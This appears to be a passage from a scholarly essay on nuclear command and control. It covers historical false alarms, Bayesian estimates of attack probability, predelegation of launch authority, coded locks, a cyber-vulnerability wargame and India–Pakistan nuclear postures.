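Official papers from the time document these American cases, but most of what outsiders know about the most famous Soviet case comes from interviews the participants gave years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system showed one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations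 with Washington were very bad. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that an American attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system, and that the ground radars showed nothing, but he admitted he had never been certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the sensors.

The evidence does not show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts credit him with it. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was sound. He had no authority to launch anything, and several people above him would still have had to act. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture, a satellite alarm alone would not have led to a launch, whatever Petrov reported. Blair holds that launch on warning had become central to Soviet strategy, in which case Petrov kept a false report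 from reaching frightened leaders who had minutes to decide. His reasoning was good but not foolproof, since a small strike aimed at the leadership might well have begun with five missiles.

Russian radar worked properly in the Norwegian alarm of 25 January 1995. Scientists had launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews saw what could have been a missile from a submarine. Norway had notified Russia beforehand, but the notice did not reach the crews. Within minutes the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts still disagree about how close this came to a decision, because the main public evidence about the briefcase is that remark.

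### The exercise data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Brown explained the episode to Carter in a secret memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The operators could not immediately tell that the attack was false. David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the display showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. The simulated attack appeared at four command posts at once. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

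According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both systems were working. The threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

Accounts differ on what NORAD itself concluded. In a headline to a later release, the National Security Archive says NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way. Brown's memo supports the second version. So does a December 1979 message in which NORAD officers told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability"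 that the warning was false. Because both accounts give eight minutes, they probably come from the same record, and somebody probably omitted or misread the word "no".

Wright also writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown's account deserves more weight unless unit records contradict it. He had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote within days of the event, in a classified memo that admitted other mistakes.

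Sources disagree about the date of the telephone calls to Brzezinski. Robert Gates, a former member of his staff who later ran the CIA, wrote in 1996 that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time and said that the other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. The National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980.

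The June alarm fits Gates's account of the call better. It began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington, and the number of missiles on the displays jumped from 2 to 200 and then to 2,020. Brzezinski's note to Carter about the November alarm doesn't mention a call during the night. But none of these papers records the call, so the details depend on what Gates remembered Brzezinski telling him.

The November alarm occurred while NORAD was testing software on its main computer system, 427M. A simulated attack passed into the live display in a way that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce. The press reported a simpler cause, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was turned down for lack of money.

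Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, similar errors occurred on two consecutive days. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new West Coast radar treated a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent test data as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) includes a memo in which William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, promised to correct both errors and sent a senior official to NORAD at once to recommend further changes. However, a general was monitoring both tests, and everyone involved recognised the errors immediately.

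### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next failure came from hardware. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Brown described the results to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. On 3 June the fault lasted about half an hour. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines less than two minutes after the first false display. Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. NORAD's screen showed nothing wrong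 because its data came by another route. NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, the conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

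Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A software fix meant to catch the error had failed. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line check. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers would now compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before they sent crews to their planes. This reduces false starts, but it also delays the crews, and real missiles could reach the bombers in that time. Brown also worried that after repeated false alarms someone might ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come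 first.

### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and produces one serious false alarm a year. These figures are illustrative, although one a year is fewer than the two or three threat assessment calls that Odom described. The chance of a false alarm on any given day is 1 in 365, so an alarm is about 361 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one.

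That makes the alarm sound close to proof. Whether it is depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior probability. If *p* is the prior probability of an attack that day, Bayes' rule gives

probability of attack after an alarm = 0.99*p* ÷ [0.99*p* + (1 − *p*)/365]

If *p* is 1 in 100,000 on a calm day, then over 100,000 such days there would be one attack and about 274 false alarms. The probability of an attack after an alarm would be about 0.4 per cent. If *p* rises to 1 in 100 in a severe crisis, then over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off the alarm, and about 27 false alarms. The probability of an attack after an alarm would then be about 78 per cent.

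The sensors and the alarm are identical in the two cases, and only the leader's prior expectation differs. A false alarm is therefore most persuasive when people most fear war. Even then, a president who launched in response would have a more than one-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

Nobody can measure these priors, so a leader in a crisis would have to guess them, possibly from signals that the other side had not intended to send. If American bombers start their engines because of a faulty circuit, Soviet officers may see the preparations and think an attack more likely. Journalists raised this possibility after the June alarms, and a Pentagon official could only reply that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the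 NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and was disturbed by American "complacency" about false alerts.

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor should report the same attack, is meant to reduce reliance on such guesses. Suppose a second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks. It might also report an attack during one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms if it is fully independent, but during one in ten if the two share equipment.

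| Evidence | Probability of attack, calm day | Probability of attack, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 0.4% | 78% |
| Second sensor agrees, fully independent | 78% | 99.97% |
| Second sensor agrees, shared equipment | 3.5% | 97% |
| Second sensor working but silent, fully independent | 0.004% | 3.5% |

With these numbers, a leader's fear of war makes an unconfirmed alarm in a crisis as convincing as an alarm confirmed by a second, independent sensor on a calm day.

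The last row describes most of the false alarms that officers recognised. On 3 October 1979, on 9 November and in June 1980, they checked other working sensors and found no sign of an attack. In the example, this finding lowers the probability of attack in a crisis from 78 per cent to 3.5 per cent. But it is strong evidence only if the second sensor would almost certainly have detected a real attack. If leaders thought the enemy had an even chance of blinding or evading it, the probability would fall only to about 65 per cent. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, expects Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast to escape detection for their entire flight. A radar that detected nothing would be weak evidence against such an attack.

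### Two sensors and one computer

Supporters of early launch in the 1970s expected satellites and radars together to make warning unambiguous, because the two would almost never be wrong at the same moment. If two sensors are independent and each produces one false alarm a year at random, both would do so in the same half hour about once in 17,500 years.

The record supports this claim for the raw sensor data but contradicts it for what officers saw on their screens. In none of the American alarms from 1979 and 1980 did a satellite and a radar independently report the same imaginary attack. But in November 1979, four command posts displayed the same false attack at once because all of them were receiving it from NORAD, so the matching screens were not independent evidence. In June 1980, the fault was easier to spot because the circuit sent different numbers to different places than it would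 have been if everyone had received the same number.

The officers could recognize the false alarm because some data bypassed NORAD's computers. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts. Data from every other sensor went to NORAD first, including data from the BMEWS radars, which would be the first radars to detect Soviet ICBMs. In an ICBM attack, therefore, SAC and the Pentagon would have received the satellite report directly, but the radar confirmation only through NORAD's computers. The false display of 2,020 missiles at SAC in June was labelled as BMEWS data.

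The errors of March 1980 show another way independence can fail. A radar transmitted test data as if it were real, and a satellite station did the same the next day. The two mistakes had different immediate causes, but both came from testing the warning system while it was in use. An exercise that sent consistent false data through both channels could defeat the rule without either sensor malfunctioning.

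A real rocket can also satisfy the rule. A satellite could have detected the Norwegian rocket's exhaust while a radar tracked its body, and both readings would have been correct. Two kinds of sensor can confirm a launch but not its purpose or, in the first minutes, exactly where the rocket will land.

Confirmation also takes time. According to Global Zero, the early-warning teams must give their first confidence rating about four minutes after a launch. An ICBM from Russia would not yet be within range of the ground radars, so that rating would rest on the satellites alone. If the attacker timed its missiles to leave leaders only a few minutes to decide, they might have to choose before the radars could check the warning.

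### Estimates of accidental war and the record so far

Officials have usually found the false alarms reassuring. Brown told Carter that in November 1979 the system had corrected its errors before they could "cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged that the machines' output was false. After the June alarms, Brown said there was "no chance" that anyone would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer data.

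The optimists have a good case about the false alarms that occurred in calm conditions. The officers followed procedure by checking the sensors and had their answer within minutes, which took no exceptional insight. When the circuit failed, the president never had to join a conference or make a decision, and the bomber crews could turn off their engines. Counting every false alarm as a narrow escape from war ignores these layers of protection.

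In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair argued that once the launch-under-attack option was part of war planning, it weakened older safeguards such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Alan Borning, a computer scientist, argued in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that engineers can test a warning system's parts and simulate attacks on it, but cannot test the whole system in a real nuclear crisis, where unforeseen combinations of events are most likely. Neither argument yields a probability. Borning's also applies to reassuring estimates, because nobody can show that the system is reliable under crisis conditions that cannot be tested.

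In July 1980, Carter's domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, proposed a White House study of the chances of accidental nuclear war. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, attributed the proposal mainly to politics and pointed out that the Pentagon had already done a large study.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, estimates the annual probability of such a war at between a few hundredths of one per cent and about 7 per cent. The estimate combines public data on false alarms with assumptions about how often crises occur and how likely leaders are to fire in response to an alarm. The wide range is justified because there are no data on the most important input, the chance that a leader would believe a false alarm and fire. Counting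 more display conferences does not help much, since almost all of them ended far below the level at which anyone would consider a launch.

A simpler calculation starts from the 66 years without an accidental war between the Thule alarm and 2026. If the annual probability had been constant at 4.4 per cent, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of such a run, so a risk that high is hard to reconcile with the record. An annual risk of 1 per cent is consistent with the record, because it would produce 66 years without an accidental war slightly more than half the time.

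The annual risk was surely not constant, and most of those years were calm. The most informative false alarms are those that came when leaders already expected war, but there are very few of them. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes one on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Operators at a radar site in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

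## Who may give the order: central control and delegated authority

A false alarm could make a government fire when nobody has attacked it. Planners have worried just as much about the opposite failure, in which the attack is real but everyone entitled to order a response is dead or out of reach. An enemy might try to cause this by destroying the leaders or the command system, which strategists call decapitation. A government can guard against it through predelegation, which means giving subordinates the authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. But predelegation also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

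Nuclear weapons must always fire when properly ordered and never otherwise, and measures that serve one aim can weaken the other. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital will stop a rogue officer from firing, but also a loyal one if the capital has been destroyed. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more closely than conventional ones. That demand can make the dilemma worse, because if every order must come from one elected person, an enemy may be able to prevent a launch by killing that person.

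Political scientists call control assertive if leaders hold it tightly at the top and delegative if they spread it downward. The difference matters most when communications fail. Weapons under assertive control then stay unusable. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) calls this failing safe. If control is delegative, the people who hold the weapons can still fire them, which he calls failing deadly. He also describes a force as "failing impotent", which is how failing safe would look to a country that had just been attacked.

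Narang thinks sorting states into those with central control and those that delegate is misleading, because every state hands over the ability to fire at some point, if only with the launch order itself. He asks instead when each state does so. The United States gave much of its force that ability in peacetime during the Cold War, while Narang believed in 2019 that China would wait until very late in a war. China may now do so earlier, since it has loaded missiles into silos. Narang also distinguishes the ability to fire from the authority to do so, since a submarine crew may be able to fire without permission, and an officer with written permission cannot fire a weapon that remains locked.

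### The fear of decapitation

Much of the literature on nuclear strategy treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain. Arceneaux argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) that weak command systems undermine this assumption. This objection became prominent in the early 1980s. The political scientist John Steinbruner estimated in "Nuclear Decapitation" (1981) that fewer than 100 well-aimed weapons could damage American command centres and communications so badly that nobody could coordinate the forces. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that command systems were more fragile than the weapons they served, so leaders could not expect to keep a nuclear war limited.

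Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) criticised analysts for comparing arsenals while neglecting the system for directing them. Davis (2020) credits the book with drawing attention to weaknesses in early warning, command procedures and security. Such weaknesses can cancel the advantage of hiding missiles at sea. If a valid order has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching a submarine, its missile is no more likely to reach its target than one in a silo with a one-in-ten chance of surviving an attack.

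Command systems are fragile partly because governments want control. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains this with network theory. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them, such as the internet, can lose a lot of nodes at random and still work, while one with a few large hubs and few paths can collapse after losing one or two. But the centralised network is more efficient and easier to control, so a state may reasonably prefer it for nuclear orders.

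Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), suggested that the president is less like a trigger than like a safety catch that keeps other triggers from firing. If he was right, decapitation would leave the attacker facing commanders whom nobody could call off, and it might not disarm the United States. By 1985 the debate had grown heated. Carter (1985), a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote that analysts were describing the problem "in lurid detail". One of the possibilities he listed was that the United States was a "paper tiger", unable to retaliate.

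### Eisenhower's instructions, 1957–1960

The United States had been delegating authority for decades when these books appeared, though the public knew almost nothing about it. In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved advance instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. On 22 May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation, and officials spent the next three years turning it into orders for commanders. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the text with parts still classified.

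The authority went to the heads of SAC, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held it between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They could use it only against a major attack, and only when there was no time or no way to get a presidential decision. The listed cases included a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles fired at it from a submarine, and a major assault by "Sino-Soviet" forces on large American forces abroad.

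The delegated authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a lawful successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft), from February 1957, restricts any use to the necessary number of weapons and military targets and requires an immediate report to the president. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allows retaliation only if a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", officers have authenticated it through procedures the president approved, and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs. The parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reach their targets.

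Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself. At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them and that each would have to certify he had shown them to nobody. In November 1959 he asked the Pentagon to brief the commanders in person, to make sure nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

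Despite these serious precautions, the instructions still left commanders a lot of discretion. They did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. According to Burr, if Warsaw Pact troops had suddenly overwhelmed the Americans in West Germany, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but he tolerated the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

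The restriction of this authority to a few senior officers may also have failed in practice. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied Pacific command arrangements as a RAND analyst, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that radio contact between Hawaii and Washington broke down for part of nearly every day. According to Ellsberg, the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had therefore given similar authority to officers below him, whose own links to Hawaii often failed too. Ellsberg was writing more than fifty years after the events, but if he was right, the president could not be reached for part of many ordinary days, a condition Eisenhower had meant to apply in a catastrophe.

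### What later presidents did

Kennedy left the instructions in force. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. In 1964, Johnson approved a new version of the instructions much like Eisenhower's.

In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers asked him to change a plan called Furtherance. If the president was dead or missing, the plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, so a commander following it after an attack by the Soviet Union alone could have destroyed China as well. The advisers recommended that commanders respond only against the country responsible and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. They also wanted to replace the single document with two.

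The record after 1968 is thin. Feaver and Geers report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke at least some of the delegated authority, but planners were still debating the option in the 1980s. In Blair's account, President Clinton and Perry, by then his Secretary of Defense, quietly rolled back predelegation around 1993 but left the codes with the military. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that unnamed sources told the press in 1998 that some elements survived. Blair's account and the 1998 claim could both be true, because commanders can lose the authority to fire but keep the means. It is not publicly known whether any American commander has such authority today.

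### Coded locks and the two-person rule

In 1958, Iklé, then at RAND, led a study of accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions that recommended coded locks on weapons and a requirement that no one handle them alone. The second recommendation became the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to be present wherever somebody could arm or launch a weapon. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

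A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into the weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, and modern PALs allow only a few tries. Narang points out that a good PAL delays unauthorised use but does not rule it out, since someone with enough time and skill might bypass it.

Coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) came into use because of the American nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with allied pilots ready to take off and sometimes only one American sentry, armed with a rifle, on guard. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Many commanders disliked the idea because a jammed lock or a code that never arrived could leave them unable to fight. The Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War,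 arguing that a submarine might lose contact when it needed the code. It relied instead on requiring several crew members to cooperate in a launch.

SAC had similar objections, which are the background to a famous story about Minuteman missiles. Their launch centres had a device, separate from the warhead, that required an eight-digit code before the missiles would accept a launch command. In 2004, Blair wrote that SAC had set the code to eight zeros and that his crew's checklist required them to make sure the dials still showed zeros. He said that real codes were introduced in 1977. In 2014, the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Without the documents, Blair's story is plausible but unproven. He had worked with the equipment but was describing it thirty years later, and the Air Force, which had the records, also had a reputation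 to protect.

Locks and predelegation work against each other. A commander who is meant to act after losing all contact with Washington must already have the codes, so the lock cannot stop that commander from launching without authorisation. It can still stop a thief, an ally or a junior officer. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with predelegated authority is necessarily able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command.

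### The argument for predelegation

A supporter of predelegation could argue that an attack might kill the president or cut communications before any order went out, and that no successor could take over in time. The supporter could add that commanders would use their authority only as the president had specified, and that an enemy who expected all this would gain nothing from decapitation and would be less likely to try it.

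Few people dispute that an attack might prevent the president from giving orders. Critics of predelegation argue that a government can build sturdier communications and put command posts in aircraft instead of delegating authority in advance. Feaver and Geers answer that protecting the network against every possible attack would cost too much even if engineers could do it, while predelegation is almost free. Their point about cost is fair, but it leaves out the harm a mistake could cause.

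**No successor could take over in time.** By law, authority passes from the president to the vice president, the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. Many of these people work in the same city. In 1981, Scowcroft said that apart from the Secretaries of Defense and State, the possible successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command. Authority could instead pass down the military chain of command, but Feaver and Geers doubt that this would be constitutional. Doing so could also produce "multiple presidents" if officers lost contact, regained it and lost it again. Predelegation avoids some of this confusion because the orders still legally come from the president.

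If submarines at sea can retaliate, however, officials may have days to find out who is president. A country with such a force could brief the president's successors properly and keep them in separate places, which would make the second premise much weaker.

Delegation assumes that commanders will stay within their instructions. General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC until 1957, gave civilians reason to doubt this when he told a presidential commission that year that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Eisenhower's instructions required an attack to have happened already. LeMay was an extreme case, and most officers with this authority have apparently never come close to using it. But even a loyal commander would have to apply rules written years earlier to an emergency that was only vaguely imagined at the time. Specific rules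 may not fit that emergency, and loose ones leave the president's decision to the commander.

Delegating authority can deter an enemy from a decapitation strike only if the enemy knows about it. The United States kept its arrangement secret, which Ellsberg found paradoxical, and the first published references appeared only in the early 1980s. Soviet officers may have guessed that authority had been delegated, since they could hardly assume that a whole nuclear arsenal depended on one life. Full disclosure would be risky too, because an enemy who knows exactly who can fire, and when, also knows whom else to attack.

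Feaver and Geers think the case for delegating authority is stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles that once guarded North America against bombers. Those missiles had only a short time to work, and a missile launched by mistake would have exploded in American or Canadian airspace instead of over Soviet cities, which would have been terrible but much less likely to start a war.

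### Two cases

Suppose that a first salvo destroys Washington and the main command bunkers, and the head of Strategic Air Command cannot reach anyone. Under Eisenhower's instructions, the commander would confirm through the approved procedures that nuclear weapons had struck the United States, try to reach the Joint Chiefs, and then order retaliation. In this case predelegation works as its supporters promise, because without it the survivors might spend hours looking for a lawful president.

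Even so, predelegation ensures only that somebody will retaliate. That may be enough for deterrence, but it is a poor way to run the war that follows if deterrence fails. Before the 1968 changes, retaliation might have struck a country that had not attacked. The commander might also know very little about which enemy forces remained, and nobody with political authority could accept a ceasefire.

Suppose that Washington is intact, but a commander abroad loses contact and comes to believe that it has been destroyed. The instructions give him no authority, because no attack has "in fact" occurred, but he cannot check this without contact. He would send what he thought was a lawful order, and his subordinates could not tell that it was unlawful.

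Something close to the first half of this case happened on 24 November 1961, when SAC headquarters lost its lines to NORAD and to the radar at Thule at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be independent, so an attack seemed more likely than a coincidence, and SAC readied its alert bombers. A bomber already flying near Thule reported that the base was still there, and engineers traced the failure to a single piece of telephone equipment in Colorado. Eric Schlosser describes the episode in *Command and Control* (2013).

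The number of people with authority also matters. If each of *n* commanders has a probability *q* of wrongly concluding that the conditions for firing exist, and their errors are independent, then

probability of at least one mistaken order = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, a purely illustrative figure, the probability of at least one error among seven commanders is 0.7 per cent. If each commander has passed the authority to ten subordinates, 77 people hold it and the probability rises to about 7.4 per cent. Real errors would not be independent. A shared fault like the one in Colorado would make this probability somewhat lower for the same *q*, but several commanders might then fire together.

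At most, the two cases support a narrow form of predelegation, in which a few senior commanders may order nuclear strikes only in retaliation, and only when they have both lost contact with the capital and confirmed nuclear explosions on their country's own territory. Loss of contact is far too common to be enough on its own. Eisenhower's rule for SAC came fairly close to this standard, but his rule for forces overseas did not, and commanders lost contact most often overseas.

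### A wargame about vulnerable command systems

Few governments will reveal how they would react to losing their command system, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied the question by running a game with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it at the Naval War College, several American universities, a nuclear laboratory and sites abroad, as well as online. About 71 per cent of the players were American, more than half were senior professionals, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

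Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario and then answered surveys individually. They had no live opponent, so every team faced the same situation.

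The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber exploit (a secret way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons) and whether it learned that the neighbour had the same power over it. Both descriptions gave the exploit a high probability of success but left it unclear how long the effect would last.

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
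|---|---|---|
| Exploit and own vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Own vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The game gave little support to many theorists' expectation that a vulnerable state would strike before it lost the ability to. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Of the players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought it had made them more restrained. One of them doubted whether the team's nuclear deterrent "was real".

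Vulnerable teams instead looked for ways around the problem, and many chose predelegation or automation. One team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the neighbour of this. Another wrote of "dead hand orders", meaning retaliation that would go ahead without the leaders (the Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known real example). A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch if the neighbour attacked with nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war".

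That last condition would turn a conventional defeat into a nuclear war. The first plan is hardly safer, since a computer fault can look like a cyberattack, and a commander could then retaliate for an attack that never happened. The players wanted to preserve deterrence, and several saw delegation as a signal that would discourage the neighbour from using its exploit. Their plans reduced the pressure to fire first but made an accident more likely.

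The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on nuclear use. Schneider and colleagues found delegation and automation in the teams' written plans and survey answers, but they quote striking examples without giving percentages, so a reader cannot tell how much more often vulnerable teams delegated than the others. The exploit was also deliberately unrealistic, since a real command system with several independent channels would be hard to disable all at once. And players who write a plan in an afternoon do not have to live with the risks of letting a general fire without asking. Still, the game shows that people under this kind of pressure, including those with professional experience, readily think of delegation and may attach very loose conditions to it.

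### India and Pakistan

A ballistic missile can cross between India and Pakistan in well under 15 minutes, and in about five over the shortest routes, which would leave a leader almost no time to decide. As far as outsiders can tell, neither country has permanently delegated the authority to order a nuclear strike, even though the short flight times give both a reason to do so.

Pakistan worries less about a sudden missile strike than about an invasion by India's stronger army. Narang puts the chance of a sudden missile strike at "essentially zero". Pakistan plans to deter an invasion by threatening to use short-range nuclear missiles, such as the Nasr, on the battlefield. In peacetime it reportedly keeps these weapons in storage under tight central control, with the warheads separate from the missiles.

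Narang expects this to change quickly once the Indian army mobilises. Troops would fit the warheads and move the missiles out. There might then be few physical locks to stop the officers in charge from firing, even if the rules still required an order from the top. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least this part of the force must fail deadly if its communications break down, and a former head of India's nuclear forces has suggested that India would try to disrupt those communications. Narang writes that Pakistan could then have ten red lines instead of one, because each of the ten brigadiers with a Nasr battery would have to judge whether the country was about to fall.

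Short distances thus affect Pakistan mainly through the ground war. A battery commander has more time than a president facing incoming missiles, but may have even less information, and Indian troops could overrun the weapons. The danger is again that a field commander makes a mistake, but the safeguard is weaker because firing depends on a judgement about the survival of the state, which is much harder to verify than a nuclear explosion. Pakistan may accept this danger deliberately, because the prospect of losing control could deter an invasion.

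India can wait longer before handing nuclear weapons to officers in a war, because it faces no comparable threat of conventional defeat by Pakistan and has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Narang notes, however, that India's posture has become more ambiguous, and that its submarines may have to be able to fire from the moment they leave port.

A constitutional amendment in Pakistan created a four-star Commander of the National Strategic Command in November 2025, and Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif gave the post to General Aamer Raza in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026). He oversees nuclear command and reports through the army's chain, according to *Pakistan Army*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). A commentary in Asia Times argues that control remains centralised because the prime minister still chairs the National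 Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. The amendment may well have strengthened the army's hold on the weapons in peacetime. Neither the EUAA report nor the commentary establishes whether a Nasr battery in the field would need a code from Rawalpindi or Islamabad before it could fire.

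## How plans and organisations narrow the choice

Even if only one person may order a nuclear strike, that person can order only what planners and crews have prepared, often years before. Bureaucratic inertia is an organisation's tendency to keep an existing plan, procedure or deployment after circumstances or its leaders' wishes have changed, because changing it would mean more effort, risk or loss of standing for its members than carrying on. The survival of an old arrangement does not prove inertia, since the government may still think it right. A better test is whether the government would choose the same arrangement if it were starting from nothing.

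Inertia can affect a nuclear decision through plans, routines and postures. Plans written in advance limit the options a leader can order. Routines, once triggered, follow steps that nobody has reconsidered for the current situation. Postures, such as keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes, may remain in place after the reasons for adopting them have gone. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a president with a long list of options might still be unable to stop a routine that had already begun.

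### Allison's organisational process model

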